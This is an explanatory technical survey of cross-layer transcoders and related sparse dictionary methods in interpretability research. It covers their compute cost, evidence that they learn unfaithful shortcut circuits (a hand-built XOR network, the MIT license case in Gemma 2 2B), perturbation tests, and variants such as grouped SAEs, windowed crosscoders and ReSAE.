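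The total compute needed to train a CLT can be large. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-center GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, training a CLT with 5 million latents on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. The smaller CLT would have about 67 billion weights, around 25 times as many as the model it is meant to explain.

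As with weakly causal crosscoders, skipping inactive latents could avoid most of the computation, reducing the total by a factor of up to half the number of layers. The decoders still take up memory, though, and a CLT that doesn't fit on one GPU has to be split across several, which have to exchange data. In Ameisen and colleagues' setup, a CLT needs as much computation per GPU as PLTs do, but it multiplies network traffic by the number of layers.

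Many research groups can train CLTs for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open software library and reports training a CLT on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The CLT had 65,536 latents per layer and was trained on 300 million tokens. For this model and GPT-2, the library's CLTs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than those in the table, but the models and prompts differ, and the number of active latents may differ too.

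### A fairer comparison on GPT-2

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode jointly replicated the method on open models. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a test on GPT-2 small in which each PLT had four times as many latents as a layer of the CLT, so that both designs had about the same number of weights. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, at least up to a few hundred active latents per token. The researchers describe the PLTs' performance as "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

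The advantage therefore doesn't come only from having more weights. But the test used the replacement score, which rises whenever paths get shorter, so it can't show whether the CLT's shorter paths are correct.

The replacement score can also fall when a replacement model's predictions improve. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained one set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. This reduced the difference between the two output distributions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

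Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a way to get the benefits of a CLT with less compute. *Skip PLTs* add a direct linear path from each MLP's input to its predicted output. A latent's output at layer 3 then passes through the linear paths of layers 4, 5 and so on, so the latent affects later predictions without needing its own decoders there. If all features change in the same way from one layer to the next, this should work nearly as well as a CLT.

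On GPT-2, skip PLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs but mostly had lower replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear path carries forward errors as well as features. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs had some advantage over ordinary PLTs, but a smaller one than CLTs had.

Another variant, the *incremental CLT*, saves memory by making latents from different layers share the decoder that writes to a given layer. It did about as well as PLTs with the same number of weights, and about as well as a CLT when a linear path was added. This suggests that many of a CLT's separate decoder directions may be unnecessary, though the researchers were still investigating the result. They also don't know what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

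### A circuit that researchers already knew

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a CLT on a task that was already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that, for any year in the prompt, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire's CLT had 589,824 latents and an L0 of 79, and its replacement model matched GPT-2's next-token prediction 59 percent of the time. The CLT found relevant latents without any special adjustment, but they differed from the known neurons. One of the most influential latents promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14.

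The latents are this narrow partly because Goodfire chose them from a single prompt about 1711. Sparsity also favors specialized latents, since a latent that covers only a few years is active less often. The experiment shows that a CLT can find useful structure in a model from another company. It had no PLTs for comparison, though, so it doesn't show whether writing to several layers helped. Some studies, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still use PLTs to find circuits.

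### Little difference in vision models

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image half is a transformer that divides each picture into patches and processes them as tokens, along with a summary token that it uses to classify the picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly after transcoders replaced all 12 MLPs for every token.

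| Images | Original model | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

The PLTs did slightly better on all three sets of images. When the researchers replaced the MLPs only for the summary token, the CLT did better by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, but both designs were so close to the original accuracy that a large difference was unlikely.

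Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's latents contributed to the CLT's predictions. If c(i→j) is what the latents at layer i contribute to the prediction ŷ(j), their score is

c(i→j) · ŷ(j) / ‖ŷ(j)‖²

averaged over tokens and images. The scores for each layer's prediction add up to 1. For image patches, most of the prediction came from the layer's own latents, so the CLT behaved much like a set of PLTs. For the summary token, the contributions came from many layers.

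This may explain why the CLT had no advantage when it needed to handle the patches. It also suggests that how much layers share can depend on the kind of token, even within one model. But the study compared classification accuracy and didn't build attribution graphs, so a CLT might still shorten the paths in a vision model without improving its predictions.

### How much goes to later layers

In the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, some latents wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly all the way to the last layer, and most were somewhere in between. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines this in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, it divides the squared length of the decoder directions for later layers by the squared length of all its decoder directions.

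Most latents had a share above 0.8. The exceptions were mainly in the late layers, where a distinct group had shares of around 0.5. Each of these latents had an encoder direction close to that of a single neuron in the original MLP. In every layer the researchers examined, latents that resembled a neuron more closely tended to write less to later layers.

A latent can reach a share of 0.8 without favoring any layer, by writing equally to its own layer and four later ones. An early latent in Gemma 2 2B can write to more than 20 later layers. Late latents have fewer layers left to write to, which by itself lowers their share. If the MLP outputs also get longer with depth, as they do in many models, using squared length gives extra weight to the later layers.

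The paper treats the pattern as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model's computation. This argument relies partly on a test of PLTs that compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Using only the latents that closely matched a neuron gave about the same similarity, while using only the others gave about 0.05.

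A faithful CLT could show the same pattern because of cross-layer superposition. If several layers jointly compute a feature, no single neuron has to match it, and its latent should write to several layers. Testing each MLP separately would then understate how well the latent matches the model. A fairer test would treat several consecutive MLPs as one unit and compare the group's response with the CLT's combined predictions for those layers.

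## How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps of a computation

A CLT latent can write to every later layer, so a CLT can predict a late layer's output directly from early information and skip the steps in between. Lange and colleagues demonstrate this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), using a small network whose algorithm they wrote by hand.

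### A circuit with known weights

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. There are two MLP layers and no attention, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

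If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For any other values of a and b, it is 0. So either e or f is on when a and b differ, and either g or h is on when c and d differ. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and a set of PLTs for comparison. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT had no active latents in the second layer and produced both layers' outputs with eight latents in the first. Four of these each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected that one of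 the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding outputs.

It is easy to write such a latent by hand. For example,

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 if a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. If it writes e and g at the first layer and i at the second, it gives the right answer without ever reading e or g. The CLT is a lookup table from inputs to outputs, whereas the real network computes i from e, f, g and h.

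The PLTs kept the second step. Their second-layer latents read only the intermediate values e, f, g and h, and were active only when the whole expression was true. A PLT needs something active in the second layer, because no other latent can write there. But it could have used four latents like the one above, since the original inputs are still in the residual stream. In this case, training produced the simpler solution of one latent that reads e, f, g and h.

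### Does it matter if the answers are right?

One objection is that a single MLP layer could compute the whole expression, so a one-layer CLT might be a good description. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that the purpose of a CLT is to explain how the model solved the task, not only to reconstruct its outputs.

Unfaithfulness can also lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, so it matters even to someone who cares only about prediction. For example, suppose the toy network receives inputs other than +1 and −1, such as a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The real network computes e = 2 and i = 1. A table of four handwritten latents like the one above, one for each true case, gives i = 0 because no latent passes its threshold. A second-layer latent that copies the real neuron still gives 1. The trained CLT's latents have different weights, so its exact error would differ, but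 training on 16 inputs doesn't push it to match the network on other inputs.

Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on other data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two programs can multiply correctly and give the same answers for every input, even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The difference in method may not matter for many uses of interpretability, but it matters for finding out whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, which is one of the uses Lange and colleagues have in mind.

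### Why training favors the shortcut

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents. When both XORs are true, a dictionary that follows the real circuit has three active latents, two in the first layer and one in the second. A table needs only one. Averaged over all 16 inputs, a latent for each neuron gives an L0 of 1.25, while a table with a latent for each of the 12 inputs that produce any output gives 0.75. (These counts use the network's raw values. Lange and colleagues standardized the activations before training, so the L0 of about 2 in their CLT isn't comparable.)

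The one-step table needs more latents in total. With ten XORs instead of two, it would need 1,024 latents to produce the final answer, while the real network would still need only one second-layer neuron. But the sparsity penalty applies only to active latents, and at most one of the 1,024 would be active at a time, so dictionary size is the main limit on this kind of shortcut. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for language models, which receive a much larger range of inputs.

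The usual penalty for CLTs adds to the incentive. Like the joint norm for crosscoders, it depends on the length of a latent's decoder directions when they are joined into one vector. A latent that writes to nine layers with a length of 1 each therefore has a penalty of √9, or 3, rather than the 9 that summing the lengths would give. Writing to a tenth layer adds only about 0.16 to the penalty, while a new latent at a later layer adds 1.

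For their CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues also put this length inside a tanh function, which levels off at 1. The table shows the penalty when the activation and both of the penalty's constants are 1.

| | Without tanh | With tanh |
|---|---|---|
| One latent writing to one layer | 1 | 0.762 |
| One latent writing to nine layers, joined length | 3 | 0.995 |
| One latent writing to nine layers, summed lengths | 9 | 1.000 |
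| Nine latents writing to one layer each | 9 | 6.854 |

With a tanh sparsity penalty, a latent that already writes to one layer can write to eight more layers and increase the penalty by 0.233, less than a third of the increase from adding one new latent.

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix to try first was to sum the separate lengths, because one latent writing to nine layers would then be penalized as much as nine latents. They had not tested it. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, experimented a little with summed lengths and saw little difference in how L0 was spread across the layers. The lengths of the decoder directions varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

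The table suggests why the change did so little. Once the tanh has leveled off, summing the lengths raises the penalty for writing to nine layers only from 0.995 to 1.000. Summing has a larger effect on weak activations, where the tanh is still nearly linear. Even without the tanh, summing would only remove the reduction in the penalty for writing to many layers. In the XOR network, a first-layer latent that writes only i would incur exactly the same penalty as the correct second-layer latent, so the penalty would not favor the correct one.

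### Where the active latents are

If CLTs in real language models take the same shortcut, their early layers should have more active latents than their late ones. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. In the CLT, L0 was much higher in the first layer than in later ones, often more than three times as high. In the PLTs, it was similar at all layers. Lange and colleagues trained the PLTs jointly, with a single summed loss, so that joint training alone couldn't explain the difference.

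However, a faithful CLT could show the same pattern. Merging copies of a feature, as with the seven Copenhagen latents, moves latents from late layers to early ones whether or not the CLT skips real steps. Uneven L0 is a reason to check a CLT more closely, but we can't tell from it what the missing late latents would have represented.

The pattern also looks different in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. For each token, their method keeps the 360 strongest latents across all layers combined, so training determines how many each layer gets. If latents in the early layers could provide most of the reconstruction, those layers could have ended up with most of the 360.

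The middle layers got the most active latents, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16. These layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer ten latents, the share of variance left unexplained was over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 and only about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of latents a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of unexplained variance.

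Both ends of the model still fit the shortcut explanation to some extent. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct, and layer 36 received only 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early latents being able to write to all later layers with little downside. Their selection rule even favors such latents. It ranks latents by activation times the length of their concatenated decoder vectors, so a latent that writes equally to nine layers instead of one gets triple the score. The middle layers still received the most latents, which suggests that early latents can't easily replace what those layers compute. A JumpReLU CLT, with a penalty on the number of active latents, distributed them much more unevenly, from 1.35 to 28.49 per layer, but peaked at the same layer.

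Compared with ten latents per layer, the reallocation worsened reconstructions in the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 percentage points, and improved them in the other 27. The replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. Taking latents away from the last layers could have raised the score just by shortening the paths, so the increase doesn't show that the circuits became more faithful.

To see where the influence on a model's output comes from, Lange and colleagues also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and added up the positive edges from latents in each layer. The running total grew roughly linearly with depth for PLTs, whereas nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for a CLT. They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.

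Hanna and Piotrowski trained the CLT, while the PLTs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. The measure also assigns each edge to the layer where a latent reads. If a CLT latent reads at layer 1 and affects the output mainly through what it writes at layer 20, all of its influence counts toward layer 1. This alone would produce some concentration in early layers, though perhaps not as much as they found.

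### Two accounts of the MIT license

Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT license, a short legal text that accompanies much open-source software. Lange and colleagues studied how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents lead to the answer. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs, including "build", "fill" and "bake". Together they give "sell" a probability of nearly 100 percent. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar, and memorization adds a small correction.

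The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active on the commas in this particular list. They get their input mainly from latents in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group. A researcher with only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word of a memorized text.

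To check that the present-tense latents were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents were active where expected in 11 of the first group and in none of the second. Steering against two of these latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". On a made-up license, it similarly led to predictions such as "publishing" and "printing". The latents are therefore not specific to the memorized text, which is the main argument against a CLT that absorbs them into a license latent.

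The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two latents are at layers 22 and 25 of a model whose last layer is 25. That close to the output, subtracting a direction that raises the scores of present-tense verbs will lower those scores, even if the model never computes "present-tense verb" as a separate step. The activity test is more informative, because it shows that the residual stream at those layers differs between such lists and other text. It doesn't show how much the model relies on this difference when it recites the license.

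One critic objected that the CLT may simply have missed a middle-layer feature in this one case. Lange replied that the sparsity loss makes such misses systematic, and said that more case studies were in progress. But Lange also said that CLTs fail on memorized sequences for reasons the researchers couldn't yet explain. If this CLT represents the license poorly, the missing latents may have little to do with the incentive to skip steps. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds no newer results and calls the evidence from language models preliminary.

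### PLTs can invent mechanisms too

Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right about the license and the PLTs wrong. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives some reason to take this seriously, since it shows that a single-layer transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the model doesn't have.

Olah's model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons can do this for each number:

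|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on varied data learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, account for about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that detects this input and outputs the whole answer. Memorizing the answer takes one active latent instead of the three that the correct mechanism needs, so pressure for sparsity favors memorization. Olah found that such latents depend on both this pressure and repetition in the training data.

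The MIT license meets both conditions if the training text contains many copies of it. Either kind of transcoder could then have learned a license latent regardless of how the model memorized the text. This makes the license a difficult test case, because the model, the CLT and the PLTs may each have memorized it differently.

PLTs still have less room to depart from the model's computation between layers. Each one has to predict its own MLP's output from that MLP's input in a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. A CLT also has to match every layer's output, but it can compute layer 20's output from layer 1 in one nonlinear step, where the model may have used many.

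A latent can also be an artifact of a particular training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares pairs of transcoders trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. In the largest pair, with about a million latents each, only 22,000 latents in one had a close match in the other, and these made up 13.7 percent of the activity. An extra step in a PLT graph may therefore be such an artifact rather than a step that the CLT missed.

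Olah suggests training transcoders to match the model's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes with a small change in each input. In the absolute-value model, changing the first number affects only the first output. In a transcoder with the memorizing latent, the same change affects all three outputs that the latent writes to. Adding a penalty for this mismatch removed the memorizing latent, although some other latents were still slightly off. Computing the whole table would take a lot of compute for a large model, but comparing how the model and the transcoder respond to random small changes gives the same penalty on average. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match, because superposition probably adds small effects to the real Jacobian that are unrelated to the features in use.

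### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues recognized in their original paper that a CLT could reconstruct every activation in its training data and still use different mechanisms from the model. They therefore tested whether changing the real model had the effects their attribution graphs predicted.

For 20 prompts, researchers removed each latent in the graph and measured how the downstream latents changed. They compared these changes with the graph's estimates of how much each latent influences the others, counting all paths between them. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at ranking which latents matter to which others. The comparison ignores sign, so it doesn't test whether the graphs correctly show if one latent promotes or suppresses another.

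Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Direct effects are linear when attention is held fixed, so subtracting the first latent's output will almost always reduce the second's input as predicted. Indirect effects are a better test. If latent A activates B and B activates C, removing A should also weaken C.

A second limitation is how they remove a latent that writes to several layers. As with an acausal crosscoder latent, subtracting it at every layer could remove too much, so they use *constrained patching*. They first compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers, then hold the MLPs at those values and let the later layers run normally. They measured the correlation of 0.72 with a range covering the latent's own layer and the next two.

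This method can hide a skipped step within the range. Suppose a researcher removes the handwritten XOR latent at both layers. The patch deletes e and g from the first layer's output and i, the final answer, from the second's. The answer disappears, as the CLT predicts, but only because the patch removed it directly. If the researcher patches only the first layer, the real second layer loses its inputs, e and g, so i still disappears. The CLT doesn't predict this, because none of its latents takes e or g as input.

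In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the real model and to the local replacement model, then compared the effects at later layers. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over more layers. The effects gradually diverged in direction, and their sizes could become completely wrong, possibly because the replacement model holds the normalization factors fixed. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction. This could be because they have more room for lookup tables, but the test wasn't designed to check that explanation.

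PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then built up slightly faster. If skipped steps were the main source of error in CLTs, one might expect PLTs to do clearly better after several layers. But a PLT path has more steps, and each adds its own error, which may partly offset the benefit of not skipping steps. Averages over many changes also can't rule out serious mistakes in particular circuits.

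Many of Anthropic's case studies used a less strict check. The researchers changed whole groups of latents at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. This can confirm that a group of latents matters, but it is much less useful for detecting steps missing from the graph.

### Breaking the handoff between layers

Lange and colleagues propose a more direct test to distinguish a skipped step from cross-layer superposition. Layer B depends on layer A's result in a multi-step circuit, but not in cross-layer superposition. They would therefore prevent B from reading A's result, leave everything else in place, and see whether the behavior persists.

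Removing all of A's output wouldn't be enough to tell the two cases apart, because it would weaken the feature in both. Suppose the final feature normally has a strength of 1. The table shows the strength that would remain after each intervention. In the amplification case, A writes the feature at half strength and B doubles it.

| | A's output removed completely | Only B prevented from reading A's output |
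|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer superposition, each layer writes half | 0.5 | 1 |
| Amplification | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-step circuit | 0 | 0 |

If the second layer of the XOR network can't read e, f, g and h, its neuron computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 even when the expression is true. The CLT's latents read only a, b, c and d, so they still predict i = 1 for the four true cases.

The directions of A's and B's outputs can provide a preliminary clue. Lange and colleagues argue that if A writes along a direction almost at right angles to B's output, A isn't merely contributing to the same feature. The XOR network easily passes this check because e and i have separate directions. In a language model, feature drift complicates the check, since an MLP may pass on the same feature in a new direction.

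The handoff test is also harder to perform in a language model. An MLP writes many features at once, so hiding its whole output from the next layer would disrupt much more than the step being tested. The researcher has to hide only the part that represents the suspected intermediate feature. For the license, this could mean finding the earlier latents that activate the present-tense group, hiding their output from layer 22 alone, and checking whether the model still prefers "sell" to "selling". Other layers may carry the same information, so the model could still prefer "sell" even though layer 22 normally uses the handoff. If the CLT has skipped the step, it has no latent for the intermediate feature, so the researcher has to get the direction to hide from PLTs, individual neurons or some other source.

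## Sharing across only some layers

A CLT latent can skip a step only if it reads before the step and writes after it, so limiting each latent to a few neighboring layers limits how many steps it can skip. The limit also reduces the number of weights, and it suits models whose neighboring layers resemble each other more than distant ones do. But a feature that spans more layers than the limit allows will need several latents.

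### One SAE for each group of layers

*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's layers into groups of neighbors and trains one SAE per group. Each SAE works like a multi-layer SAE within its group, so each latent has the same direction in all of the group's layers.

To form the groups, they measure how far apart two layers' residual stream vectors point:

distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

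This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. They average it over 10 million tokens. The distance between two groups of layers is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other. Each layer starts as its own group, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the chosen number remains. The last layer always has its own SAE because its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern.

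The table shows some of the groupings for the first 11 layers of Pythia-160M. The third column gives the largest distance within each group, averaged over the groups. Ghilardi and colleagues report the compute saving for six SAEs, and the other savings follow from their formula for compute.

| SAEs | Groups of layers | Average largest distance | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Every layer alone | 0 | 0% |
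| 8 | 0–1, 3–4, 5–6, the rest alone | 0.075 | 26% |
| 6 | 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 | 0.179 | 43% |
| 4 | 0–2, 3–6, 7–8, 9–10 | 0.267 | 60% |
| 2 | 0–6, 7–10 | 0.372 | 77% |
| 1 | 0–10 | 0.450 | 85% |

Quality fell slowly at first as the groups got larger, but once the average distance passed about 0.2, reconstruction error and the harm to the model's predictions both rose faster. A single SAE for all the layers did worst. Ghilardi and colleagues therefore use the smallest number of groups that keeps the average below 0.2. This gives six SAEs for Pythia-160M, nine for the 23 layers they grouped in Pythia-410M, and six for the 15 in Pythia-1B. The savings in the two larger models were 53 and 54 percent.

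The grouped SAEs left fractions of 0.108, 0.138 and 0.182 of the variance unexplained in the three models. Each was about 0.015 higher than with separate SAEs, an increase of between 9 and 16 percent. Replacing a layer's activations with the grouped SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by about 6 percent, which was 0.6 percentage points more than with separate SAEs. In an automated test, the latents were about as easy to interpret as those of separate SAEs.

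Some of the lost quality may come from having less training data per layer. Each SAE trained on a billion vectors, no matter how many layers it covered, with one layer chosen at random for each token. An SAE for four layers therefore received only about 250 million vectors from each. Training on every layer of every token, as Lawson and colleagues did, would eliminate most of the savings.

Grouping was still a better way to save compute than giving every layer its own smaller SAE. At equal compute, it left 3 to 6 percent less variance unexplained and reduced the added prediction loss by 16 to 21 percent. Groups of nearly equal size, formed without measuring any distances, reduced the added loss by 15 to 27 percent, although they hardly improved the reconstructions. For predictions, sharing an SAE between neighboring layers seems to matter more than where the groups begin and end.

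The cutoff of 0.2 is also less strict than it appears, because a layer on its own counts as a group with distance zero. In the six-SAE version of Pythia-160M, the five pairs have an average distance of 0.21, and even the two most similar layers in the model are about 0.19 (34 degrees) apart.

Ghilardi and colleagues plotted how active each latent was at each layer in its group, over a million tokens. Latents tended to be most active at one layer but were also active at neighboring layers, especially in the larger models. Like the curves of Yun and colleagues, these plots combine many tokens, so they don't show whether a latent stays active across layers on a single token.

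### Crosscoders with a window

Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar limit on crosscoders. They assigned each latent a window of K neighboring layers and let it read from and write to only those layers. Setting K = 1 gives separate SAEs, and setting K to the number of layers gives a full crosscoder. They hoped that an intermediate K would keep most of the benefit of sharing with much less compute.

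They found no such width. The loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all of them. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a full crosscoder with fewer latents and the same training compute, so narrowing the window had no particular advantage over reducing the number of latents.

The steady change as the window widened suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they span, and that many span much of the model. If nearly all features lasted about five layers, widening the window to five should have helped a lot, and widening it further should have made little difference. Many of the decoder lengths in the 18-layer crosscoder also decreased gradually with depth, which fits this interpretation.

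But the line doesn't directly give the distribution of feature lengths. A feature present at 12 layers needs 12 latents with one-layer windows, six with two-layer windows, three with four-layer windows and one with a 12-layer window. Most of the copies disappear while the window is still narrow, even for a feature this long. A crosscoder latent can also span more layers than any one feature, by merging features that are active on the same tokens.

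The quality of grouped SAEs fell faster beyond a certain point, while windowed crosscoders had no such point. This may be because a grouped SAE needs a feature to keep its direction throughout the group, and a crosscoder doesn't. Features may stay active over more layers than they keep the same direction. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because the turning point for grouped SAEs appeared when Ghilardi and colleagues plotted quality against angular distance, not the number of layers.

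### Cross-layer transcoders with a shorter reach

Lange and colleagues suggest letting each CLT latent write only to the next few layers, for example five, partly to stop latents from skipping steps and partly to save compute.

For a model with 80 layers, a full CLT has

80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240

decoders, one for each pair of a layer that latents read from and a layer they write to. If latents write to their own layer and the next four, there are

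80 × 5 − (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 390

The subtraction accounts for latents in the last four layers, which have fewer layers left to write to. If "the next five" means five layers in addition to the latent's own, the total is 465. The limit removes 86 or 88 percent of the decoders, depending on the reading. With the limit, the number of decoders grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

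The disadvantage of limiting a CLT's reach is longer paths in attribution graphs. If seven consecutive MLPs all write the Copenhagen feature, a full CLT can use one latent, PLTs need seven, and a CLT with a reach of five needs two. With that same reach, a feature that all 80 MLPs write would need 16 latents.

A shorter reach also wouldn't stop a latent from skipping steps within it. The XOR network has only two layers, so a limit of five would change nothing there. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that latents could still merge steps, and that several shortcuts could follow one another. They expect the limit to help mainly because many of the problems they saw involved latents that jumped over a large number of layers.

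They had not tested the idea, and there don't seem to be any published trials of it. Some indirect evidence comes from image models. In the CLTs of Chatzoudis and colleagues, the latents that contributed most to a layer's prediction were usually at nearby layers, across all datasets and model versions tested. A short reach might therefore do little harm for image patches. It would probably do more harm for the summary token, which relied more on earlier layers.

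The evidence from language models doesn't settle the question. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures how much of each latent's decoder length in two open CLTs goes to later layers, but this measure doesn't distinguish the next layer from the twentieth.

Other groups have reduced the computation CLTs need while keeping the full reach. Zhuo and colleagues skip inactive latents in the decoders, which is simple in their design because every token has the same number of active latents. This made each training step 2.9 times as fast. The CLT still has 666 decoders for 36 layers, whereas a reach of five would leave 170.

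The software library *decode clt* offers another option, in which all of a latent's writes share one decoder, so GPT-2 small needs 12 decoders instead of 78. Like the multi-layer SAE, this option assumes that a feature has the same direction at every layer. It also doesn't prevent skipped steps.

### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate dictionary at each layer but try to remove the repetition before training. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map from each one to the next. If h(x) is the residual stream at one chosen layer and h(y) is the residual stream at the next, they train the second SAE only on the remainder:

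r(y) = h(y) − (A h(x) + c)

The matrix A and the offset c come from a linear regression on 500,000 tokens. Because A can rotate and stretch vectors, it can account for some feature drift as well as for features that stay the same. But it can't move every feature independently if the model has more features than dimensions.

The first chosen layer has an ordinary SAE. Each later layer's reconstruction starts from the one before it. In Pythia-1.4B, where the chosen layers are 0, 6, 12 and 18, the chain is

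ĥ(6) = A₁ ĥ(0) + c₁ + r̂(6)

ĥ(12) = A₂ ĥ(6) + c₂ + r̂(12)

ĥ(18) = A₃ ĥ(12) + c₃ + r̂(18)

where r̂ is what the SAE at that layer reconstructs. A feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 18 needs a latent only at layer 0, and the maps carry it forward.

Poduval and colleagues tried three spacings between the chosen layers of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. A gap of four gave seven layers between 2 and 26, a gap of six gave five, and a gap of eight gave four. They compared each ReSAE with ordinary SAEs of the same size, trained on the full activations at the same layers.

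| | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: variance explained | 82–90% | 78–86% |
| Pythia: classification accuracy with five latents, 40 active per layer | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemma: classification accuracy with one latent, gap of four | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemma: classification accuracy with five latents, gap of four | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Gemma: added prediction loss with all chosen layers replaced in turn | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

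The ReSAE's latents were also less similar to one another in both models and at all three gaps in Gemma, as expected if they repeat less.

The last row of the table shows what happens when researchers edit several layers in one run, so that each SAE after the first receives a vector changed by earlier replacements. At every gap in Gemma, the ReSAE roughly halved the increase in loss. The model still gave the correct next token 52 to 66 percent less probability than normal, compared with 80 to 91 percent less with ordinary SAEs. When every SAE received activations from an unmodified run, the ReSAE added only 0.03 to 0.06 to the loss. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in the sequential test when few latents were active, but the ReSAE did better at 160 active latents per layer.

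Part of this advantage may come from the ReSAE using more latents for the final reconstruction. Everything the model computes after the last edited layer depends only on the vectors written there. An ordinary SAE rebuilds those vectors from its own active latents, about 160 per token in Gemma. The ReSAE also uses the active latents from all the earlier chosen layers, up to about 1,120 with a gap of four. The two designs have the same total number of active latents, and the ReSAE is designed to reuse earlier ones, but the test doesn't show that its latents are individually better.

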